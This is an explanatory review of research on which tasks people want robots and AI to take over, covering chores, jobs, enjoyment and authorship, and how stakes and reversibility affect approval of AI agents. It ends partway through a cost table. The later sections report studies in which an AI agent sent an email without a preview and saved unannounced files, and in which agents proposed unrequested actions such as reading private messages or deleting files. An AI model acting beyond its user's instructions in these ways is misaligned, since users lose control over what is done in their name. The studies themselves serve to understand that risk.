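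A truck with a mechanical arm protects workers' backs, but it leaves one driver operating a joystick in the cab, often monitored by sensors and cameras. The RAI Institute, whose researchers wrote the study, argues that engineers should look for ways to make jobs safer without making them worse in other ways. Fewer injuries may well justify the new truck, but workers could reasonably resent losing the parts of the job they liked.

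Employers may also see dangerous work differently from the people who do it. According to *Humanoide Roboter als Mittel gegen die Fachkräftelücke* (2026), a release from the German digital industry association Bitkom, seven in ten industrial companies see humanoid robots as a way to reduce accidents. This shows that companies are interested, but it does not show whether their workers would welcome the robots.

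### Occupations that seemed to suit robots

*Beyond Dirty, Dangerous and Dull* (Takayama, Ju and Nass, 2008) asked the public about jobs instead of chores. Each of the 250 participants saw 28 occupations, drawn at random from 812 in a US Department of Labor database. For each occupation, they marked on a seven-point scale whether robots or people would be more capable, and which they would be more comfortable with if both were equally capable. The researchers then used experts' ratings of the occupations to find which characteristics predicted the answers.

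Participants favored robots for jobs that require memorization, keen perception, practical hands-on work or service to others. They favored people for jobs that require artistry, previous experience, evaluating information or dealing with many kinds of people. Hazards, physical work and routine did not significantly predict a preference for robots. However, participants preferred people for jobs with good working conditions, which gives some support to the usual view that robots should do unpleasant work.

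Together, these characteristics and the wording of the scale accounted for only 4 to 6 percent of the variation in the answers. Half the participants saw a scale with "both robots and people" at its midpoint, and the other half saw "either robots or people". Answers were more favorable to robots with the first wording. Takayama and colleagues conclude that people prefer robots that work with humans to robots that replace them. But the label also changes what a middle answer means, so part of the effect may come from the scale.

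Asking about ability rather than comfort made no significant difference, so participants don't seem to have distinguished between jobs robots could do and jobs they should do. Takayama and colleagues suggest that people might draw this distinction more sharply once they know more about what robots can do. In 2008, 87 percent of participants had never owned a robot.

The chore survey and the job survey may differ because of who would be affected by the robot. People rating mopping are thinking about their own free time, which they would gain if a robot did it, while people rating roofing are usually thinking about a stranger's job. The stranger would avoid the danger but also lose the wage.

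### Cleaning a floor and bathing a parent

People are much keener on robots for cleaning floors than for care. In YouGov's *Two in five Americans are interested in having a household robot*, 93 percent wanted help with cleaning floors and 55 percent with elderly or child care. These percentages are probably of the 38 percent of Americans who were interested in a robot. Dirt and danger alone don't seem to explain the difference, because bathing an elderly parent, like cleaning a floor, is wet, tiring work that can hurt your back. Nakajima and colleagues note that caregiving jobs carry a higher risk of muscle and joint disorders.

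Other surveys show a similar gap. News4Jax's *Most Americans unwilling to let robots in their homes* reports an older Brookings Institution survey in which 20 percent were interested in buying a robot to clean their home, but only 9 percent in one to help care for a child or aging relative. *People are warming up to robots at work* (Hale, 2026) reports growing support for workplace robots but low trust in them for caregiving. Cleanzine's *People want robots in warehouses and factories; not hospitals or schools* (2026) describes similar findings from Hexagon, which makes robots and so has an interest in the subject.

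None of these results is specifically about bathing. Before their survey, Li and colleagues removed activities that involve other people or live animals, because the simulation could not handle them. The list that cleaning topped therefore had almost no care tasks.

When a robot mops a floor, only the result matters. A parent being bathed may be cold, embarrassed or in pain, and may want a helper who notices and responds. In the capability–personalization framework, bathing needs personal treatment, unlike mopping. Both the parent and the family caregiver also have to accept a bathing robot. A daughter may be glad to stop lifting her father, while he refuses to let a machine touch him. Or he may prefer the machine because he would not have to undress in front of her. Surveys of possible buyers can miss the person being bathed. A robot that only lifts the father into the bath might be acceptable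 to both, because it would take over the heaviest part and leave the washing to his daughter.

### Demand for home robots

By August 2026, people could buy or hire a humanoid robot for housework. Maule's *Would you trust a humanoid robot with your household chores?* describes a robot that folds shirts and costs about $20,000, and a San Francisco pilot that rents out cleaning robots for $30 an hour.

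Measured demand for home robots depends on the question. Consulting.us' *Consumers interested in home robots, but not willing to pay up yet* (2025) reports a survey by the consultancy Altman Solon in which 65 percent of American consumers were interested in owning an advanced home robot. In Verasight's *Buying an Optimus-like robot assistant remains unlikely*, an August 2025 survey of 1,000 American adults, 11 percent said they were likely to buy a robot like Optimus, Tesla's humanoid, and 73 percent said they were unlikely to. Some respondents may have been reacting to Tesla rather than to home robots.

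In YouGov's survey, 43 percent of men wanted a household robot, compared with 33 percent of women, although American women spend about twice as much time on housework. Adults under 35 were also more likely to want one, at 52 percent, than those aged 55 and older, at 26 percent, some of whom need more help at home.

Price is a large obstacle. In the Altman Solon survey, 68 percent would not pay more than $5,000 for a robot. In Germany, nearly half of people can imagine using a humanoid robot at home, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Fast jeder Zweite will Roboter im Haushalt helfen lassen* (2026). But Bitkom's *Humanoide Haushaltsroboter wären vielen mehrere Tausend Euro wert* (2026) reports that only 28 percent would pay at least €5,000, and Matta's *5.000 Euro für einen Roboter, den es noch gar nicht gibt* reports that only 5 percent would pay €10,000 or more. Renting could help, since $20,000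 would pay for two hours of robot cleaning a week for more than six years.

Even robot vacuums, which are much cheaper and do the most popular chore, are far from universal. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 13 percent of American adults have one that uses AI. The true figure may be higher, because some owners may not know that theirs does.

Privacy concerns are harder to resolve by renting a robot. Maule notes that a remote human operator steers some supposedly autonomous robots through difficult tasks, so a stranger may be able to see into the home. Four of the eight chores that people most wanted a robot to do are in the bathroom, where a camera is least welcome. According to Rhein-Zeitung, many Germans already fear hackers and a loss of control with smart-home devices. A hacked humanoid could move around and pick things up as well as watch.

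Safety also depends on the chore. A robot vacuum that fails usually leaves some dirt behind, but a humanoid that fries eggs could start a fire. Maule says companies usually film their robots in tidy, controlled settings, so buyers can't tell from a video how well one would work in a cluttered kitchen. Most of these objections are about performance, and a cheap, safe robot that kept its video inside the home would resolve them, but it wouldn't make people want a robot to do things like open their presents.

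## Work that people want to keep

Workers may want to keep doing parts of their job themselves, even parts that AI does well. They may enjoy a task, want to keep up a skill, or want the result to be their own. They may also fear losing their job if an AI can do the task. Improving the AI doesn't resolve any of these objections, and it makes the fear of losing a job more reasonable.

People can want to keep one task in their job and hand another to AI. In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) describe a nurse who found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful, but found recording vital signs less meaningful. They asked 202 American workers how pointless their computer-based tasks felt. For each standard deviation increase in how pointless a task felt, the desire for AI to do it rose by 0.39 points on a five-point scale. The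 tasks that felt pointless were often routine, such as processing loan applications, while those that felt worthwhile often involved making decisions or working with people.

But AI can also take over work that people find satisfying. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares 505 occupations and finds that jobs exposed to earlier automation were less satisfying than others, while jobs exposed to language models are slightly more satisfying. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, found a similar pattern for tasks, apparently using the same group of workers as Ghia and colleagues. Workers were more likely to associate a task with happiness and freedom if AI could plausibly do it or speed it up. But the team used a language model to extend the ratings from 171 tasks to 10,131, and a similar link with creativity disappeared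 when they used only people's ratings.

### Authorship

In *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026), creative workers reported less intrinsic motivation (the wish to do something for its own sake) when they worked with AI. Their average score was 4.93 without AI and 4.08 with it (effect size 0.50). Extrinsic motivation (from rewards such as pay) fell less than half as much. AI seems to have reduced the appeal of the creative process more than the appeal of the result.

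People can have control over a result without feeling that it is their own. Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, asked people to describe one task they had done with AI that felt like their own and one that didn't. Work felt like theirs when they had led, revised or rewritten it, but not when they had only approved the AI's suggestions. Some felt strong ownership of projects they couldn't have completed without AI. In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), participants felt about equally in control of decisions whether or not they used AI, but felt less ownership in every version that included it. Asking someone to approve an AI's work may preserve their authority but take away what they valued in the task.

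A weaker sense of ownership can affect what people do later. In *Optimized but Unowned* (2026), people felt less ownership of goals that an AI had written for them. This difference accounted for 32 percent of the effect of authorship on whether people had acted on their goals two weeks later.

### What 1,500 workers wanted to automate

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. The survey covered 844 tasks that people can do on a computer. Participants talked about their work in a recorded interview, then rated only tasks they had done themselves. For each one, they rated how worried they would be about losing their job if an AI could do the task completely, and how much they enjoyed the task "without thinking about salary". They then rated how much they would want the AI to do it, from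 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

For 46.1 percent of tasks, the average was above 3 ("moderately"), which Shao and colleagues count as a positive attitude. Strong views were uncommon, with 7 percent of tasks averaging 4 or more and 6 percent averaging 2 or less.

Workers who gave a rating of at least 3 could choose several reasons for wanting automation from a list. In 69 percent of cases, they said it would free up time for higher-value work. They said the task was repetitive in 47 percent of cases, that automation would improve quality in 47 percent, and that the task was stressful in 26 percent. Workers who gave low ratings had no similar list of reasons for refusing automation.

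Tax preparers rated scheduling appointments 5.00 on average, the highest possible score. Editors rated writing articles and stories 1.60, and graphic designers rated creating designs 1.78. Logistics analysts wanted help with analyzing operations (4.33) but not with contacting potential vendors (1.50).

Workers in arts, design and media were positive about using AI for only 17.1 percent of tasks, an unusually low share among the sectors. They often wanted AI for the tedious parts of a project. One art director wanted it to make the workflow less repetitive, but added, "No content creation." This suggests strong task identity, meaning that people see the task as part of who they are and enjoy it for its own sake.

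The scores for single tasks are less reliable than they look, because workers often disagreed about the same task. After allowing for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, Shao and colleagues estimate a variance of 0.066 between tasks and 1.254 between answers about the same task. Each task had about eight ratings at most on average, so a rough estimate of the reliability of a task's average is:

0.066 / (0.066 + 1.254 / 8) ≈ 0.30

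Only about 30 percent of the variation in the task averages would therefore reflect lasting differences between tasks, and the rest would depend on who happened to answer. The low score for the arts is probably more reliable, because it combines many tasks.

Workers with more than ten years in their occupation wanted automation slightly more than those with one or two years, by 0.23 points. The more experienced workers may have grown tired of the routine parts of their work, or felt more secure in their jobs.

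### The Human Agency Scale

Shao and colleagues also asked how much a person should be involved when AI helps with a task. Their Human Agency Scale has five levels:

- H1: The AI does the task alone.
- H2: The AI needs a little human input to do its best work.
- H3: The person and the AI are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: The AI needs human input to complete the task.
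- H5: The AI can't function without continuous human involvement.

Workers rated their own tasks, and 52 AI experts rated what was technically feasible, with at least two experts for each task. The two groups chose the same level of human involvement for 26.9 percent of tasks. Workers chose more human involvement than the experts for 47.5 percent and less for 25.6 percent.

H3 was the workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations (45.2 percent). Stanford HAI's *What Workers Really Want from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a summary from the university's AI institute, wrongly presents this as the share of workers who want an equal partnership. Editing was the only occupation in which workers mostly chose H5. The experts mostly chose H1 for 16 occupations, including computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents.

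Shao and colleagues describe the workers' answers as how much involvement they want, but the question asked how much collaboration would be "needed" to complete the task effectively. A worker who chose H4 may have wanted to stay involved, or may only have thought that the AI would fail without help. The gap between workers and experts may therefore exist partly because they disagree about what AI can do.

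### The four zones

Shao and colleagues sort tasks into four zones by how much workers want them automated and how well the experts think AI can do them. They intend the zones as a guide to where to develop and deploy AI.

| | AI is capable | AI is not yet capable |
|---|---|---|
| Workers want automation | Green Light Zone (43.1% of tasks) | R&D Opportunity Zone (12.7%) |
| Workers do not want automation | Red Light Zone (31.6%) | Low Priority Zone (12.6%) |

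The top row adds up to 56 percent rather than 46.1 percent, probably because it includes tasks that averaged exactly 3. Desire and capability were only weakly correlated (0.17), so what AI could do was a poor guide to what workers wanted it to do.

Shao and colleagues also matched tasks with startups funded by the investor Y Combinator, and 41 percent of the matches were in the Red Light and Low Priority zones. They call this a mismatch, but those zones contain 44 percent of all tasks, so the startups seem indifferent to workers' wishes rather than drawn to tasks that workers don't want automated.

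The experts' H5 rating for mathematicians is clearly out of date. In early 2025, one mathematician in the survey called AI "useless at this moment". Another hoped that a much stronger tool would one day fill gaps in proofs and translate them into Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. AI now does both, and has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The low capability ratings for office tasks, such as monitoring budgets, are probably out of date too. The experts' other H5 occupation, aerospace engineering, is harder to judge, because some of the work is testing and maintaining real aircraft.

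As AI improves, tasks move from the right column of the table to the left. If AI became capable of every task and workers' wishes stayed the same, the Green Light Zone would grow to 56 percent of tasks and the Red Light Zone to 44 percent. Better AI would then increase both wanted and unwanted automation.

### Preferences in everyday life

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, extended this kind of survey beyond paid work. Between April and July 2026, they asked 289 American adults about 45 scenarios in nine areas of life. Each person saw one randomly chosen scenario from each area and rated, from 0 ("none") to 4 ("the entire amount"), how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it.

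| Area | Average | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | Booking flights and hotels |
| Communication | 2.37 | Drafting emails |
| Learning and skills | 2.26 | Practicing a language |
| Household | 2.09 | Finding recipes |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | Canceling unused subscriptions |
| Workplace | 1.96 | Reviewing job applicants |
| Physical health | 1.95 | Keeping track of medication |
| Creative work | 1.93 | Writing stories or articles |
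| Mental health | 1.51 | Writing a journal |

Mental health is the clear exception, where people wanted no AI involvement in 31.8 percent of cases. The other eight areas are within half a point of each other. Communication may rank high because its scenarios included translation, scheduling appointments and contacting customer service, which are less personal than talking to a friend. All participants had used AI and 62 percent had a positive attitude to it, so the general public would probably give lower scores.

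Wheeler and colleagues then modeled what went with a preference for more automation, allowing for the fact that each person gave nine answers. The statistically significant factors were:

preference = baseline + 0.473 × trust in the AI + 0.200 × wish for the AI to lead + 0.164 × previous AI use for the task + 0.074 × expected savings − 0.077 × worry about losing fulfillment

Previous use is either 0 or 1, and the other factors are on five-point scales. The baseline depends on the area of life and on characteristics such as age and income. Privacy concerns made no significant difference once the model included the other factors.

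Fulfillment seems to matter, but much less than trust. The model predicts that someone who is extremely worried that life would become less exciting or fulfilling will score 0.31 points lower than someone who isn't worried at all, a difference of four steps on the scale. A four-step difference in trust corresponds to a difference of 1.89 points. In a second analysis, each step of worry about fulfillment reduced the odds of wanting a higher level of automation by 20 percent (odds ratio 0.80), while each step of trust tripled them (3.03).

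The model may understate how much this matters. Losing one task rarely makes someone's whole life less fulfilling, so someone who enjoys cooking could still report no worry. People who want to keep a task probably also don't want an AI to lead it, and the model counts that wish separately. Wheeler and colleagues asked how people felt about doing each task, but left the answers out of the model. They also offered "I enjoy doing this task myself" as a reason for refusing automation, but don't report how many chose it.

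### What people say without prompting

Wheeler and colleagues argue that people often want AI to do much of a task while a human keeps authority over important decisions. The open-ended answers they collected give this limited support. Everyone who wanted at least a little automation described how the AI should perform the task. Of the 2,156 usable answers, 66.2 percent included a request for assistance, such as suggestions or guidance, 48.0 percent included a request for the AI to carry out the task, and some included both. Only 8.8 percent included an explicit request for human oversight or control. One person wanted to approve an appointment before the AI confirmed it.

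The 8.8 percent figure is better read as a minimum than as the share of people who want control, because the answers were unprompted and people often leave out what they take for granted. Someone who asks for recipe ideas, for example, may not mention that they still expect to decide what to cook. The question also asked how the AI should perform the task, which invites people to describe the result they want rather than their own part in it. People who wanted no automation never saw the question, though some of them may care most about control.

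However, not every request for assistance shows a wish to stay in charge, because "help me with this" can be a polite way of asking someone to do the whole thing. A direct survey question about oversight would also be unreliable, because people give up nothing by agreeing that a human should have the final say. A better test would let people use one agent that asks for approval and another that doesn't, and record which they keep using.

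Unprompted answers probably understate job fears too, because workers who don't mention losing their job may still worry about it. When Shao and colleagues asked workers how they envisioned using AI, 28 percent expressed a fear, concern or negative feeling, and 23 percent of those mentioned losing their job. That is about 6 percent of all the workers surveyed, although Stanford HAI reports the 23 percent as if it applied to everyone.

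### Enjoying a task and needing the wage

People may want to keep a task because they enjoy it or because it pays their wage, and the two reasons call for different responses. A job guarantee might satisfy someone who fears being replaced, but not someone who would miss the work.

It can be hard to tell from a preference alone why workers want to keep a task. In Shao and colleagues' survey, ticket agents' desire to automate tracing lost baggage averaged 1.50, one of the two lowest scores. The agents may be protecting their jobs, or they may like helping people. Travelers just want their bags back, and in Wheeler and colleagues' survey, tracking a lost bag was one of the five scenarios in travel, the area where people wanted the most automation.

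Shao and colleagues found that workers wanted less automation of tasks they enjoyed (correlation −0.28) and of tasks whose automation made them worry about their job (−0.22). Both correlations are weak, and they don't show how much each reason matters independently of the other. The two reasons may well overlap, since people often enjoy what they are good at and rely on it for their living.

The other surveys only partly fill this gap. Wheeler and colleagues didn't ask about job loss, but most of their scenarios were unpaid, so their result for fulfillment suggests that wages aren't the only reason people keep tasks. Ranjit and colleagues asked separately about satisfaction, status and job security, but used the answers to study which tasks are exposed to AI rather than which ones workers want to keep.

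An experiment can set the wage aside. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, asked 800 people to act as managers and assign projects to a human or an AI. Participants saw how accurate each would be, and how much more or less the human would enjoy the project than their usual task. The human would do the usual task if the AI got the project, so no job was at stake. The first 200 participants' choices fit this model:

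probability of choosing the human = σ(b + 0.09 × accuracy difference + 0.03 × enjoyment)

Here, accuracy difference means the human's accuracy minus the AI's, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Before rounding, the weight on accuracy is 3.46 times the weight on enjoyment, so a human who was 10 points less accurate than the AI needed to enjoy the project about 35 points more than their usual task to make up for it. Participants gave more weight to sparing someone unpleasant work than to giving them enjoyable work.

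The other 600 participants also saw how important each project was. For them, one point of accuracy was worth 3.0 points of enjoyment when the stakes were low and 6.1 when they were high. This suggests that people treat enjoyment as a legitimate reason to give work to a human, though these managers were imaginary and gave up nothing themselves.

Workers may also avoid AI to protect their reputation. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 remote workers to categorize images with AI recommendations and offered the prospect of a longer contract. The workers followed the AI less often when their evaluator could see that they had relied on it, and they performed worse. They feared that heavy reliance would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgment. People who use AI little at work can therefore still be willing to use it in private.

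Surveys could separate enjoyment from wages more directly by asking each worker twice how much of a task they want to automate, once as things are and once supposing their job and pay were guaranteed. The difference between the two answers would estimate how much of the resistance comes from fear of losing pay. Any remaining resistance would come from other causes, such as enjoyment, authorship or doubts about the AI. Shao and colleagues told workers to set salary aside when rating their enjoyment of a task, but not when rating their desire to automate it.

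## Stakes and whether an action can be undone

In two experiments on stakes, more people chose a human over a more accurate AI when an error would be serious. We might expect the opposite, because the managers in Collins and colleagues' experiment cared more about accuracy when a project was important. But serious errors are often permanent or public too, and people may be reacting to that rather than to the seriousness.

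### Severity, reversibility and visibility

Stakes are how much harm an error would do. Reversibility is how fully someone can undo an action, and how much effort or money that would take. Visibility is whether other people see the result. We might call an action risky because its stakes are high, because it is hard to undo, or because others will see the result, but an action can have any one of these features without the others.

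| | Nobody else sees it | Other people see it |
|---|---|---|
| Small loss, reversible | Moving a thumbnail image to the trash | Moving a meeting in a shared calendar |
| Small loss, irreversible | Permanently deleting the thumbnail | Sending a colleague an email with a typo |
| Large loss, reversible | Picking the wrong version of an assignment, before the student submits it | Taking a shop's website offline |
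| Large loss, irreversible | Permanently deleting the only copy of a thesis | Sending a confidential contract to a competitor |

The thumbnail example comes from *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a set of scenarios for testing when AI agents should ask before acting. If a user tells an agent to clean up the generated files in a folder, the agent can reasonably move a thumbnail to the trash, because the user can restore it for 30 days. Permanently deleting it under the same instruction is harder to justify, because the user can't restore it.

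Reversibility is a matter of degree. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu et al., 2026) sorts an agent's actions into three kinds. An agent can fully reverse some actions, such as filling in a draft. It can only compensate for others, for example by sending a cancellation after a mistaken announcement. It can do nothing about the rest, such as a completed financial settlement. Undoing an action doesn't always undo the harm. A shop can put its website back online, but some customers will already have bought elsewhere.

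Mistakes in many high-stakes tasks are hard to reverse. A crash can kill someone, and a wrongly convicted person can't get back their years in prison. A study that compares serious tasks with trivial ones therefore often varies reversibility as well, even if the researchers only meant to vary the stakes.

### Choosing a less accurate human

In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (2023), Filiz, Judek and colleagues gave 143 German students the role of a businessperson who offers a service. Each student saw one of six services and chose whether an algorithm or human experts would provide it. The algorithm succeeded 70 percent of the time and the humans 60 percent. Students earned €4 if the service succeeded, so choosing the humans cost them €0.40 on average.

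The students first rated how serious the decision was, from 0 to 10. The averages were 9.42 for evaluating MRI scans, 8.88 for driving passengers and 8.68 for assessing criminal case files. They were lower for choosing recipes (7.87), matching people for dates (6.33) and forecasting the weather (5.52). In the three more serious scenarios, 49.3 percent of students chose the humans, compared with 29.2 percent in the other three (p = 0.014).

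Filiz and colleagues found that people avoided the algorithm most often when failure would do the most damage, even though it was the better option. They call this result a tragedy, and had predicted the opposite because they expected people to think more carefully about important decisions.

However, the scenarios differ in more than severity. The three serious ones raise moral questions that a weather forecast doesn't. Students may also have found the success rates more believable in some scenarios than in others. Weather forecasting already relies on computers, while a driving service that fails three times in ten is hard to imagine, whether the driver is a human or a computer. Someone who doubted the 70 percent figure for self-driving cars might have chosen a human driver because they expected a better result.

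Filiz and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations by dividing the six scenarios into two groups of three in all ten possible ways. Only the division by seriousness gave a statistically significant difference. They also found that the chance of choosing the algorithm fell by 3.9 percentage points for each extra point of perceived seriousness, and argue that this holds whatever the scenario. But the ratings depended partly on the scenario, so neither analysis can fully separate seriousness from other differences between the scenarios. Earlier findings were mixed. Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova varied how badly an algorithm's error affected people, for example through the loss of a job or a loan, and found that severity made no difference.

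### One decision with different consequences

Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, fixed the main flaw by keeping the task the same. They asked 150 students to imagine being managers at a large company that needs outside advice on a complex decision. In this scenario, an experienced consultant is right 60 percent of the time and a specialized computer program 70 percent.

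Half the students read that the decision was minor and would barely change the company's profit. The other half read that success would raise profit significantly, while failure would reduce it dramatically and threaten the company's survival. In the low-stakes group, 13 of 75 students (17.3 percent) chose the consultant, compared with 23 of 75 (30.7 percent) in the high-stakes group.

This evidence is suggestive but not strong. If stakes made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear by chance about 5.6 percent of the time (p = 0.056). By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with anything from no effect to an increase of about 27 percentage points. The case for an effect is stronger because the researchers had predicted its direction and the 2023 experiment had found a gap in the same direction.

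The researchers put more weight on the 99 business students, who they suggest may be more familiar with such decisions. Among these students, the share choosing the consultant rose from 11.5 percent when the consequences were minor to 36.2 percent when they were serious (p = 0.008). But subtracting them from the totals shows that the share fell among the other 51 students, from 7 of 23 to 6 of 28. These numbers are too small to show that the two groups differ, but they are a reason not to treat the business students' result as the true effect.

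Another limitation is that every student earned €1 if the decision succeeded, whether or not the company's survival depended on it. Choosing the consultant therefore cost students 10 cents on average in both conditions, and the experiment measured how people react to a description of serious consequences rather than to a serious loss of their own. With more of their own money at stake, some students might have looked harder at the success rates and chosen the program, while others might have become more cautious and chosen the consultant. Filiz and colleagues say that different payments would have made no sense because each student saw only one condition, but someone who stands to lose €100 will probably notice, even without knowing what other people stand to lose.

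The loss in the serious version was also harder to undo, since a bankrupt company usually can't recover. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether students reacted to the size of the loss or to its permanence.

The results don't explain why serious consequences would make a less accurate advisor more attractive. The program's lower failure rate matters more when a failure does more harm. Students may have assumed that a consultant would try harder when the company's survival was at stake, while the program would perform as usual. Or they may have wanted a respected person to share the blame. Some may have picked the consultant because they couldn't choose the program and have a person check its advice. High stakes seem to reduce acceptance of an AI with a better record, but 69 percent of students in the serious condition still chose the program.

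### Sending an email and checking a file

The students in both experiments only chose between two sources of help. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied people using a working AI agent. Twenty computer science undergraduates completed five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. They used synthetic documents and a test email account. After each task, they rated the agent on several scales from 1 to 5, including how much they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

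| Task | Stakes, as designed | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline | Low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | High | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

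Students trusted the AI least with the email and wanted approval for it most by far. The assignment check had higher stakes, because a mistake could lead a student to submit the wrong file for a grade, but students wanted approval for it least. The differences between the two tasks were statistically significant for trust (p = 0.005) and approval (p < 0.001).

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the students first. All 20 mentioned this when asked what was confusing or risky about the task, and 18 wanted a preview. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret. The user regrets that an agent acted beyond what they would have authorized, even though it did the task well, so a better-written email would not prevent it.

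Authorization is less clear-cut than this definition suggests. The task was to send an email, and one student admitted telling the agent to send it once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for someone to review the text. The student had agreed to send an email without agreeing to that particular wording. People may need to see what an agent is about to do before they feel they have agreed to it.

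Delegation regret also appeared in a task where the action was easy to undo. When the agent planned the schedule, it saved a file to the student's folder, which surprised 8 of the 20 students. Anyone could delete the file in a second, and nobody else would see it. One student complained that the agent hadn't mentioned saving it. So irreversibility is not the only cause of the regret, and telling people what the agent has done might prevent some of it.

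Pochampally and colleagues conclude that irreversibility combined with visibility, rather than stakes alone, seems to reduce trust. The email was both irreversible and visible to a professor, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two. Students also rated the email as the least successful result, so its quality may explain part of the lower trust. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, and they may have been more used to the agent by the assignment check, which came last.

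The assignment check is also a weak example of a high-stakes action. The researchers label it irreversible, but the agent only identified a file, and the student could look at it before submitting anything. The agent only advised the student in the check, whereas it acted on its own when it sent the email. The comparison therefore shows that students could want little control over a high-stakes task when they still took the last step themselves, but not how they would have felt if the agent had submitted the assignment.

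The study had only 20 participants, all computer science students at one university, so its exact ratings are not a reliable guide to public opinion. The gap in support for requiring approval is so large that it is unlikely to be chance, but some of it is a reaction to OpenClaw's design. An agent that showed a draft before sending it might have drawn much less concern.

### Evidence on reversibility alone

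No published experiment seems to vary only whether an agent's action can be undone and measure how a sizable group of users responds. Pochampally and colleagues call for a study that varies reversibility and visibility separately while holding the stakes constant. For example, an agent could write the same message as a note the user can edit, a private log entry nobody can change, a post the user can withdraw before anyone replies, or an email.

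*DelegationBench* contains pairs of scenarios that are meant to differ in one feature, with 12 pairs each for stakes, reversibility, visibility and whether the user had asked for the action. Three computer science students judged whether the AI agent should act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. When the action was made irreversible, the share of scenarios in which at least two students would let the agent act fell by 10 percentage points. Higher stakes had the same effect, and visibility had none.

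These figures are very weak evidence about people in general. Only ten pairs for reversibility were usable, so a change of 10 points is a change in one pair. According to Pochampally, 13 of the 24 pairs for stakes and reversibility also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. The visibility pairs could not show an increase in acceptance, because the majority let the agent act in every one. They could have shown a decrease, so being visible was at least not enough to make these three people want the agent to ask.

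The three students responded more clearly to whether the user had requested the action. Their votes for letting the agent act fell from 80.6 to 52.8 percent when the user's instruction didn't cover the action, such as when the user asked only for a calendar review and the agent moved a meeting. This fits delegation regret, in which people object to an agent exceeding its instructions.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives some indirect evidence from a larger group. Participants who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of errands and travel. The agent proposed seven actions that went beyond its task, and 78 participants had to allow or deny each one. The table combines two of Yan's groups, which saw the same seven requests.

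| Action that nobody had requested | Participants who allowed it |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 86% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 44% |
| Read private messages | 40% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 38% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 36% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 36% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 26% |

Most participants allowed the phone call, even though it is irreversible and another person hears it, probably because it was useful and could do little harm. The permanent deletion was about as acceptable as buying a lounge pass. The public post was the least popular. It is only partly reversible, since the user can delete the post but can't make people forget that the house is empty. People seem to consider what harm an action could do as well as whether they could undo it. However, these actions differ in many ways, and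 nobody's real money, files or privacy were at risk.

Another 35 of Yan's participants set general rules before the simulated day began. For each kind of action, they could tell the agent to go ahead, ask first or never do it. Thirty-one chose "ask" for spending money, 31 for sending or publishing information and 29 for deleting something. Such broad categories may hide distinctions people would make in particular cases. Someone could choose "ask" for deletion to protect their thesis, but not want to be asked about every thumbnail.

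Software practitioners also say that the consequences of an action affect what they permit. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 practitioners who use AI agents and a survey of another 115. They were generally comfortable with limited, low-risk access, but drew firmer boundaries around destructive actions, sensitive data and anything outside the task. The paper recommends that agents make it clearer whether an action can be undone. Developers often can't tell this from a permission request, so they have to guess at something that might determine whether they approve it.

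Giving people a way to undo an agent's actions may increase trust. Yang and colleagues had 37 people supervise an agent through an ordinary chat and through a new interface that let them return to an earlier state and marked irreversible actions. The agent's recorded steps were the same in both cases. Average trust was 4.36 out of 7 with the chat and 5.54 with the new interface. Participants also felt more able to stop the agent and correct its mistakes with the new interface.

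Eleven participants undid something with the new interface, compared with two with the chat. The new interface also let people edit the goal directly, mark facts that the agent must not change and see independent checks of the result, so the experiment can't show how much of the extra trust came from being able to undo actions. It also measured trust in an agent that people were already supervising, so it doesn't show whether they would let the agent work without them.

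### When approval is worth its cost

A simple model shows how stakes and reversibility could combine. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a finding about how people decide. Asking a person to approve an action is worth it when:

error rate × chance that the reviewer catches the error × loss × share of the loss that nobody can recover > cost of asking

Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 2 percent of its actions, a reviewer catches 80 percent of those mistakes, and each mistake costs $500 if nobody fixes it. Asking the reviewer to approve an action costs $1, which is about two minutes of someone's time at $30 an hour. If only 5 percent of the loss is unrecoverable, approval saves 0.02 × 0.8 × $500 × 0.05 = $0.40 per action, which is less than the $1 it costs. If the whole loss is unrecoverable, approval saves $8 per action. Approval breaks even when 12.5 percent of the loss is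 unrecoverable.

The table changes one or two numbers at a time and keeps the reviewer's success rate at 80 percent, although real reviewers may do much worse.

| Situation | Error rate | Loss | Unrecoverable share | Value of approval | Worth $1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly reversible action | 2% | $500 | 5% | $0.40 | No |
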